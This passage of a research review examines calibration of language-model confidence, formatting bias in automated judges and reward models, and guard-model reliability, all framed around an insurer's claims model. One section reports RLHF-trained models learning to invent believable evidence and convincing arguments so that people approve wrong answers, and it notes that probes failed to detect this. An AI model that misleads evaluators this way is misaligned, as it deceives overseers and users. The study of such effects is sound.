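Miao and Ungar built their direction from the difference between a model's internal states before high-confidence and low-confidence statements about the same question. Steering the model by adding or subtracting this direction greatly changed its stated confidence. On maths problems, Mistral's average confidence was 64.7% without steering, 23.1% with strong negative steering and 99.0% with strong positive steering. A direction built only from maths problems also moved Llama's confidence on trivia from 24.2% down to 6.0% or up to 76.5%, but it had much less effect on Qwen. Directions from the base models also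 worked in their instruction-tuned versions, so later training had not erased them.

The prompt asked for no solution, so these large changes in stated confidence can't have reflected any change in the quality of an answer. To make the stated confidence useful, the researchers used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then chose the amount of steering that would bring the stated confidence to that target. On maths problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

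Each steered figure is the average of 50 statements on one question, and the researchers compared it with accuracy over 50 separate solutions. These averages can help identify hard claims, but they don't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same claim. An insurer with access to hidden states could also skip the steering and use the probe's prediction directly.

Kumaran and colleagues steered whether Gemma abstained, rather than the confidence number it stated. They contrasted 25 questions on which it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with 25 on which the margin was small. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so steering mostly changed how willing the model was to answer.

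The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from the "abstain" option to the real answers. This nearly restates the result, because confidence here means the probability of each option, and a model that gives "abstain" less probability will choose it less often. The direction also came from a contrast that included the probability of abstaining. The experiment shows that researchers can control how often the model abstains by intervening inside it, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses a general estimate of its own accuracy.

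### Training on examples with confidence figures

If a model has useful information but doesn't report it, training might teach it to. Cacioli tried the simplest version with Gemma 3 4B, using SFT on questions paired with an answer and a target confidence. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

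The pre-registered version failed because its training data included only questions where the model's most common answer was right. This restriction was meant to avoid training on false answers, but it removed almost every example with a low confidence target, so the model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. An insurer could easily make the same mistake by training only on correctly decided claims and adding a high confidence figure to each.

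In a follow-up that was not pre-registered, Cacioli put the other 893 questions back. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. With the same targets shuffled, it was 0.501, so the gain came from matching confidence figures to questions. However, the model used only two confidence levels. Its answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. After relabelling, two levels would be enough to divide claims into two groups, but not to choose the safest tenth. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points. On a general knowledge test outside the training data, AUROC reached only 0.616.

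The paper also compares the trained model with a "self-consistency" score that has an AUROC of 0.999. That figure overstates how well sampling agreement works, because the score counts how many of ten answers are *right*, which requires the answer key.

### Rewards for honest figures

RLCR, the Brier-reward method described earlier, trains a model on the outcomes of its own answers instead of on fixed targets. Wang and colleagues reran it on Qwen3-8B, using maths problems for training, and tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions. They also proposed a preparatory stage, CalibSFT, because models start with a narrow range of stated confidence. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of the responses from three open models stated a confidence below 0.5, so the reward had few low figures to reinforce.

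CalibSFT samples 50 answers to each question. As in DCPO, each answer's target confidence combines the accuracy of the whole group with that answer's own score. The method selects equal numbers of examples for every target value, so the model trains on the whole scale. It trains the model to reproduce the reasoning only when the answer was right, but to state the target confidence for wrong answers too, which avoids the problem in Cacioli's first attempt.

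| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR, right answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

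Rewarding only right answers barely changed the stated confidence on maths problems. Adding the Brier term to the reward more than halved ECE and raised AUROC by about 0.1. The AUROC gain is hard to reconcile with the researchers' training curve, in which RLCR's AUROC did not rise. The curve may come from different questions, and the finished models' scores matter more to a user.

RLCR lost no accuracy in Wang's tests, whereas Ma and colleagues found a loss of about four points with the same starting model. Their own method, DCPO, had a much higher AUROC than RLCR on the AIME contest but a lower average AUROC in Wang's tests (0.782 against 0.824). The ranking of these methods seems to depend on the training set-up and the tests, so one paper's results aren't enough to choose between them. The benefit of an honest-confidence reward over a reward for right answers alone is better established,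 because both studies found it.

All the methods did worse outside mathematics. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC there, although it nearly halved ECE. The insurer would see the same pattern if training on household claims lowered the model's stated confidence on motor claims without making it better at picking out errors.

The scale a model uses to state its confidence also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained RLCR with only "low", "medium" and "high", its AUROC on maths was 0.736. With whole numbers from 0 to 9 it was 0.790, and with percentages it was 0.818. With more levels, fewer answers tie on confidence, provided the model uses the extra levels.

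Often it doesn't. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, measured how many figures a model effectively uses. If *p_v* is the share of outputs with figure *v*, the number is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_v p_v^2}$$

The effective number of confidence levels a model uses is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of outputs at each level. A model that states 0.95 for 60% of its outputs and 0.90 for the rest has 1 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.9 effective levels. Models trained with plain RLVR, RLCR and DCPO all had fewer than ten, and they often stated the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

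Fan and colleagues therefore stop asking the model to write a number. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and divides the probability of the first by the total probability of both. The resulting score can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, even if the model never samples a better number. The researchers report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared, on both maths and programming. Because the score is a trained form of token-probability confidence, a customer can use it only if the vendor reveals it. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number and adds a second one, the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, to the training signal.

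### Errors that a model repeats

Even a well-trained confidence signal may miss the mistakes that matter most. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, a probe on their hidden states reached 0.73 on topics that were not in the training data. (Part of that difference may come from replacing written numbers with a probe.)

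The researchers then asked what the trained signal was measuring. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option. They also measured consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured any one option, right or wrong. With *M* options and an entropy of *H* over their probabilities, it is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 in both cases.

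On medical questions from new topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

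The same split appeared across the ten models. In those trained on arithmetic, stated confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The less a test question resembled its nearest training questions, the more stated confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy. During training, it also began to track consistency before accuracy. One explanation is that a model can detect how strongly it favours an answer on any question, but has to learn from examples where its strong preferences are wrong.

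Consistency is still useful, because models tend to be more consistent when they are right. Yax and colleagues tested modest-sized models that answered without reasoning, and a model that works through a problem might catch some errors that these could not. But the result is a reason to be cautious about any confidence signal on unfamiliar material.

The danger for the insurer is a claim like the burst pipe, where the model may overlook the plumber's letter every time and so consistently favour "covered". Training on enough past claims with gradual leaks, including the ones the model got wrong, could teach it to report low confidence on such files. Without those examples, its trained confidence would probably be high for the same reason as its sampling agreement. So when a new kind of claim arrives, such as damage from a home battery, the insurer needs people to check a sample of the high-confidence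 verdicts, even if the confidence figures were reliable on last year's claims.

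## Experiments on how people and automated judges respond to polish

The result of a sample check of high-confidence verdicts depends on the person or automated judge who marks them. If the marker is more lenient with well-presented errors, like the automated judge in the earlier example, polished outputs will seem more accurate even if they are not. An insurer can hide the formatting from its own markers, but not from the people whose votes produce the public rankings it may use to choose a base model, or from the raters its vendor used in preference tuning.

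Training a model on such ratings also makes its answers more polished. Suppose a model is right on half of its hard claims, and raters approve 90% of its right answers regardless of presentation, 30% of its wrong answers in plain text, and 60% of its wrong answers when they are well presented. Raters then approve 60% of its plain answers and 75% of its polished ones. To reach 75% approval in plain text, the model would have to be right on three quarters of the claims, which is much harder than adding headings and a confident explanation.

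### Automated judges and identical content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether formatting alone affects the verdicts of automated judges. Each of 50 questions had two answers with the same content, one in markdown (plain-text marks that produce headings, bold text and lists) and one in ordinary prose. Five judge models compared every pair in both orders, and an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The study also tested pairs in which one answer was usually much longer but added no new facts.

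The scores below are the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the first kind of answer minus the share in which it chose the second, so 0 means no preference:

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

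If a judge never called a tie, a score of +0.76 would mean it chose the markdown answer 88% of the time. The order of the answers, which worried earlier researchers, had almost no effect.

Markdown might make some answers easier to use. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose it every time, but on creative writing their scores were only +0.25 and 0. Soumik and a volunteer therefore each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o 53%. The human figure is imprecise, because even if the 60 choices were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 68%, and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, the result suggests that readers favour markdown much less than most of these judges do.

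Approving a wrong answer is a more serious fault than preferring the tidier of two equal ones. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, the judges picked the better answer between 66.5% and 83.5% of the time. Not all of their errors involved formatting.

Making the judge reason step by step before its verdict helped somewhat. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49, and it raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. A more elaborate method, which added a scoring rubric and ran each comparison in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on another test from 58.0% to 69.5%, but it also raised Claude's markdown score slightly, to 0.73. An insurer therefore can't assume that a judge that agrees well with people overall ignores formatting. Soumik ran these tests between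 April and June 2025, so newer judges need to be tested separately, which takes only a few dozen answers in two layouts.

### How reward models come to favour bold text and lists

The reward model in RLHF is also a kind of judge. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers with the loss

$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *r_w* is its score for the answer that raters preferred and *r_l* its score for the other. The loss falls as the gap between the scores widens. If the two answers differ only in bold text, the reward model can widen the gap only by giving bold text a higher score.

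Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how few such pairs it takes. They started from a public set of preference pairs, deleted those containing bold text or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added a small share of pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and its otherwise identical rival did not. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs per format, again with identical content:

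| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The 0.70% share is at most about 500 pairs. When the researchers also left the ordinary formatted answers in the data, the win rates were 89.0% for bold text and 92.5% for lists. The few added pairs can therefore account for nearly all of the preference for bold text, but the ordinary data seem to have contributed a good deal to the preference for lists.

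Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to tune Llama-3-8B. Preference tuning made the model use more bold text and lists, even with the reward model trained without biased pairs. The increase was larger with methods that repeatedly generate new answers, score them and train on the scores. These methods give the language model more chances to learn whatever the reward model scores too highly, and formatting is easier to change than content.

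### Correcting the reward model

Deleting every formatted pair from the training data is the simplest correction, but it removed 57% of the pairs in this case and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for format, whose sum had to predict the raters' choices. With *n* for the number of bold words or list items in an answer and *ρ* for correlation, they added the penalty

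$$|\rho(r_{\text{quality}}, n)| - \rho(r_{\text{format}}, n)$$

This pushes anything that rises with *n* into the format score, which developers can then discard. (One sentence of the paper has them keeping the format score, which must be a slip.)

Correlation captures only straight-line relationships. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore added a small network that tries to tell, from the reward model's hidden states, how the formatting of the two answers differs. Their method, DIR, trains the reward model to make that guess harder. The last four columns below give accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers:

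| Reward model | Bold wins | List wins | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

All three corrections bring the win rates close to the ideal 50%, and the last two do so with little or no loss of accuracy except on ordinary chat. DIR's lead in the other columns is less certain, because part of it may come from a newer model. The first three rows are the same in both papers, so Li and colleagues seem to have copied them from Zhang and colleagues, who used an older Llama model.

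These tests cover two known kinds of formatting, and a correction applied to a wider range of styles can replace one bias with the opposite one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tests an existing length correction on RM-Bench, which has an easy part, where the better answer is also the more stylish one, and a hard part, where the better answer is plainer. For one reward model, the correction raised accuracy on the hard part from 49.8% to 80.1% but cut it on the easy part from 88.4% to 59.6%, so overall accuracy stayed at about 71%. The paper's own method, which holds fixed the neurons most closely linked to length, bold text and three other features, avoided the loss on the easy part but left accuracy on the hard part at 49.0%.

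Other reward models start out worse. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs from a public arena in which style conflicted with people's preference. The models chose the answer people had preferred only 20% to 51% of the time, with an average of 33%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Liu and colleagues then edited the final layer of each model to weaken the influence of features such as length and confident wording. The edits raised the average by 18 points, to about 51%, which is still close to chance. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the average rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. An insurer therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that it has "debiased" its reward model unless the vendor also provides results on pairs where the plain answer is the right one.

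### Bold text and votes in a French arena

Reward models learn partly from human votes, which also favour formatting to some extent. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, shows users answers from two unnamed models and lets them vote for the better one. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 of these votes, covering 116 models. They predicted each vote from which two models were compared and how the answers differed in their use of bold text, headers, lists, emoji and code blocks.

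Zilinskas and colleagues found that a difference of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning for the answer with more of it. If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, the one with more bold text would get about 54% of the votes. When they also accounted for length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure, the increase in odds fell to 11.0%, or about 53% of the votes.

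Voters may have been right to prefer answers with bold text, because a clear grasp of a question may lead to both a better answer and a better-organized one. Controlling for the models' identities removes the lasting differences between models, but one model can still write a good, well-structured answer to one question and a muddled one to the next. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the arena's ranking with seven tests of capability, before and after adjusting the ranking for formatting. If formatting had only misled voters, the adjustment should have brought the ranking closer to those tests. Agreement instead fell slightly on all seven, although none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance.

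Votes also differed by conversation length. In an analysis of formatting alone, the increase in odds for bold text was 30.1% after a single question and 7.4% after a longer conversation. Perhaps voters rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model's work. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. A proper test would randomly add or remove formatting while keeping the content fixed, as Soumik did on a very small scale.

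Whichever explanation is right, the adjustment matters to an insurer choosing a base model because it moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Neither ranking measures accuracy on insurance claims, and a model whose rank changes that much needs to be tested on the insurer's own files.

### Imitation models in 2023

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues studied open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs as a cheap way to copy it (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*). Human raters were more impressed with these models than their accuracy warranted, because the models had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge.

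Zilinskas and colleagues recount that in 2024 a team working on the largest English-language arena, now called LMArena, began to measure style separately by adding length and markdown to its ranking model. This changed the ranking, but that team also couldn't tell whether it had removed a bias or a real sign of quality. In Raghavendra's comparison from the same year, an automated judge preferred the chat-trained model, which was much worse at maths, so the 2023 problem had not gone away.

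### RLHF and approval of wrong answers

Imitation models learned their style from examples. RLHF could have a worse effect because it rewards whatever people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

In the first task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The team recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to decide which answer was right. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the second task, another model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to read and run each one. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. They didn't know which version of the model they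 were judging and never saw the same question twice.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward based on general votes from an arena and another with a reward based on human judgments of similar arguments. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate | Wrong outputs that people approved |
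|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the second row, people did worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540).

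In the most useful comparison, the reading model instead earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Accuracy rose on both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than with the other rewards. On the reading task, people more often said they were unsure, because the reward did not train the model to make its explanations convincing. These results suggest that the other rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger rise in approval of wrong outputs.

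People approved more wrong outputs mainly for reasons other than good formatting. The reading model wrote more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The programs became less readable, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow them relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, people approved a program that passed all their tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

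For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when an automatic check found that its program passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this check because it resembled how people judged programs. So the same thing could happen under RLVR if the checking program is weak. For example, if an insurer rewarded its model for quoting a policy clause without checking whether the clause decided the claim, the model might support wrong verdicts with well-chosen quotations.

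Detecting such outputs from the model's internal activations may also be difficult. One type of probe detected faulty programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), but did little better than chance on the programs written after RLHF. Wen and colleagues tested small models that are now old, and their evaluators worked under tight time limits. A claims handler with an hour and the full file would probably catch more errors than these evaluators did, but one with three minutes per claim is in much the same position.

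### Explanations, advice and readers' confidence

An output can persuade its readers even if nobody trained the model on their approval. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's. It also brought people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones closer to the model's.

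The insurer could copy this by using firm wording in the "reason" field only when a tested confidence signal is high. It would have to choose the signal carefully, because if the model outputs a confidence of 0.95 for nearly every claim, as many small models do, nearly every explanation would sound certain.

People may also stop admitting doubt after an AI model gives an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer difficult questions or decline. According to IBM Think, the six questions concerned small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose them because the AI model got them wrong almost every time.

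In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, they declined 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, participants were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. According to the researchers' summary, their confidence nearly doubled with AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a larger rise, from 30% to 76%.

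Accuracy fell largely because the study used questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong, so the result doesn't show how AI affects accuracy when its advice is usually good. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative, and it also occurred when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. Participants were more careful when they were paid for right answers and charged for wrong ones, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't compare polished advice with plain advice, so the effect may come from having any answer at all rather than from its fluent wording.

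Removing the formatting keeps polish from swaying the insurer's handlers, but a bare "covered" could still discourage them from saying that the file doesn't settle the claim. They should therefore record the correct decision, or that there isn't enough evidence for one, before they see the model's verdict.

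## Fine-tuned classifiers in use and reported cases of polished wrong output

Companies already use fine-tuned models that, like the insurer's, read a text and return one of a few labels. Safety filters, also called guard models, are a useful example because researchers have measured their confidence. A filter labels a user's message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, as safe or unsafe so that software can block unsafe text. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a general language model on labelled conversations.

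### Confidence in safety filters

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early, broad measurement of how well confidence matches accuracy, using nine open filters and 12 public datasets. All nine filters can judge a chatbot's answers, and six can also judge users' prompts. The team measured confidence in each verdict as the chosen label's share of the two labels' combined probability.

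Among the filters, WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 0.144, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 0.114. The highest averages were 0.285 on prompts and 0.280 on answers. On one varied set of prompts, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard made most of their predictions with confidence above 0.90.

These averages hide large differences between datasets, and which model is better calibrated depends on the dataset. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation data and 0.681 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. WildGuard's were 0.338 and 0.063.

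A high ECE can reflect underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Liu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety training. On these, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.928 but an ECE of 0.349. An F1 that high implies an error rate of at most about 13%, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures cover the same prompts, most of the 0.349 must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

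In a side experiment that suggests why confidence can be misleading, the team replaced the chatbot's answers with a single space, so there was nothing unsafe to find. Llama Guard 3 still gave "safe" an average probability of only 0.164 when the user's prompt was unsafe, compared with 0.629 when the prompt was safe. Its output depended largely on the prompt, although its task was to classify the answer. An insurer can run a similar test by deleting the documents from a claim and checking whether the model still returns a firm verdict.

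Recalibration helped only a little. The researchers fitted temperature scaling on one dataset and applied it to the others, which lowered the average ECE on answers for eight of the nine filters, but never by more than 0.033. They also tried contextual calibration, which measures a filter's bias on an empty input and corrects for it. It lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six filters, but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241, and it made seven of the nine filters worse on answers.

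### Accurate filters with less reliable confidence

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing filters, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 from the 2024 study, with their own, LLaDA-Guard. The table below includes AUPRC, which measures how well a filter's probabilities rank unsafe texts above safe ones, and log loss, the quantity that SFT minimizes. Lower is better for ECE and log loss.

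| Filter | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.687 |

Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 filters at ranking unsafe texts, but its ECE was higher than that of Llama Guard 3, which was much worse at ranking them. Lek and colleagues also measured the confident-error rate, the share of all examples that a filter got wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard's rate was substantially higher than LLaDA-Guard's. The paper charts these rates without giving exact figures.

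The log losses give some indirect evidence that Llama Guard 4 made at least some of its errors with near certainty. Its Brier score is close to Qwen3Guard's, but its log loss is more than three times as high. A single error can add at most 1 to the Brier total, while log loss has no upper limit as the probability assigned to the true label approaches zero. Llama Guard 4's ECE is lower than Qwen3Guard's, so an insurer that looked only at ECE would have missed this.

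WildGuard's confidence is less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's, but WildGuard still had the third-lowest ECE of the 13 filters. More than half of the gap between the two comes from one of the seven datasets, which contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard labelled 77% of these prompts correctly and LLaDA-Guard 88%, so part of WildGuard's apparent confidence problem is a weakness on this kind of text.

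LLaDA-Guard differs from the others in how it reaches a verdict. An ordinary filter reads the text and predicts the label. LLaDA-Guard assumes each label in turn, hides some of the words in the text and measures how well it can restore them. Its score is

$$s = \ln p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \ln p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

and a positive score means "unsafe". The researchers argue that this makes the filter account for the whole text, while an ordinary filter can rely on a few suspicious words. As a check, they also had the trained model predict the label directly. Its average F1 over five datasets was 0.792, compared with 0.833 for the two-label method. But they give no ECE for the direct version, so the better calibration might come from the base model or the training data.

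Some filters still judge an answer partly by its prompt. When the same safe answers were attached to unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share labelled unsafe rose by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard and 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard. Both have separate instructions for judging prompts and answers, so such instructions may solve this problem without a new kind of model.

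The two studies also report different figures for the same filter. WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, was 0.198 in the 2024 study and 0.080 in the 2026 study. On OpenAI's moderation data, it was 0.338 and 0.206, respectively. The teams may have used different instructions, bins or label rules. Given these differences, an insurer can't treat a published ECE as a fixed property of a model.

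These measures also don't show whether a filter's most confident verdicts are its most accurate. ECE doesn't measure ranking, and AUPRC measures how well a filter ranks texts by how likely they are to be unsafe, rather than verdicts by how likely they are to be right. For example, ShieldGemma's smallest version had an AUPRC of 0.909 on one set of chatbot answers, but an F1 of only 0.262. It usually gave unsafe answers a higher probability of being unsafe than it gave safe ones, but that probability seldom passed one half, so it let most unsafe answers through. Lowering the threshold would fix many of these errors without retraining.

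### Fine-tuned judges outside their training data

Developers also fine-tune models to judge other models' answers. The insurer might do this to avoid sending claim files to a commercial judge. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers took four open judges and tested each on the others' test sets. The first two columns below show accuracy at choosing the better of two answers, and the last shows the correlation with reference scores for single answers:

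| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Prometheus did better than GPT-4 on its own test and far worse on the other two. Its developers had trained it to score one answer at a time, but the other tests asked it to compare two. When it scored the two answers separately, its accuracy rose to 54.2% on JudgeLM's test and 45.3% on PandaLM's. The form of the question therefore explains much, but not all, of its poor performance on those tests.

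JudgeLM's 82.4% measures agreement with GPT-4, not with people, because GPT-4 supplied the labels for both JudgeLM's training data and its test. On PandaLM's test, which people labeled, JudgeLM was 14 points less accurate.

The fine-tuned judges did badly when a wrong answer looked better than the right one. Huang and colleagues tested them on LLMBar, which Soumik later used to test commercial judges. In the four parts of LLMBar where the wrong answer is deliberately the more attractive one, the fine-tuned judges picked the correct answer between 16.5% and 46.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing in every part. GPT-4 picked it 64.2% to 76.6% of the time.

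Fine-tuning had also made the judges worse at following instructions. When the researchers asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their old output format and wrote no reasoning first. Auto-J detected invented facts 58.3% of the time with a prompt about factual accuracy and 59.6% with its ordinary prompt, so the factual-accuracy prompt did not help.

The researchers conclude that such a judge is in effect a classifier for one task. To test this, they trained a model about a twentieth of JudgeLM's size on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM itself. A small classifier may therefore be enough for an insurer with a narrow and stable task, but a judge trained on household claims is unlikely to handle motor claims well.

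These judges and the version of GPT-4 in the comparison are now old, but a more recent study found a similar limit. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested one fine-tuned judge and four fine-tuned safety filters on custom criteria, such as whether an answer could harm a brand. On average, all five did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size. One filter, Granite 3 Guardian, beat Qwen2.5-7B in four of the six categories closest to the filter's original purpose. One person labelled the test data, and some categories had only a few dozen examples.

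### Well-formed verdicts from judge models

Biskupski and Kleber also tested whether 37 general models could return a verdict in the requested format. Most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters could put the verdict in double brackets or include a valid JSON object somewhere in their reply. Only a few consistently returned JSON with no other text.

This test used 15 inputs and deliberately ignored whether the verdicts were right, so it shows that the format is easy to follow but not that accuracy is unrelated to formatting. Later stages of the study are more informative. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets or put stray spaces in field names, and a strict formatting rule would have excluded it. The researchers adapted their software to read its replies, and the model then qualified as one of the 12 judges accurate enough for the full evaluation.

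Some format failures had causes worth knowing about. Llama 3.3 occasionally refused to judge harmful text, and the software recorded the refusal as a formatting error. In a test of whether two statements meant the same thing, GPT-4o-mini and two other models sometimes answered "somewhat_similar", although the instructions allowed only "similar" and "not_similar". A schema mode would have forced them to pick one of the two. If the insurer's model writes "partly covered" when the schema allows only "covered" and "not covered", the invalid label may be the best sign that a handler should read the file.

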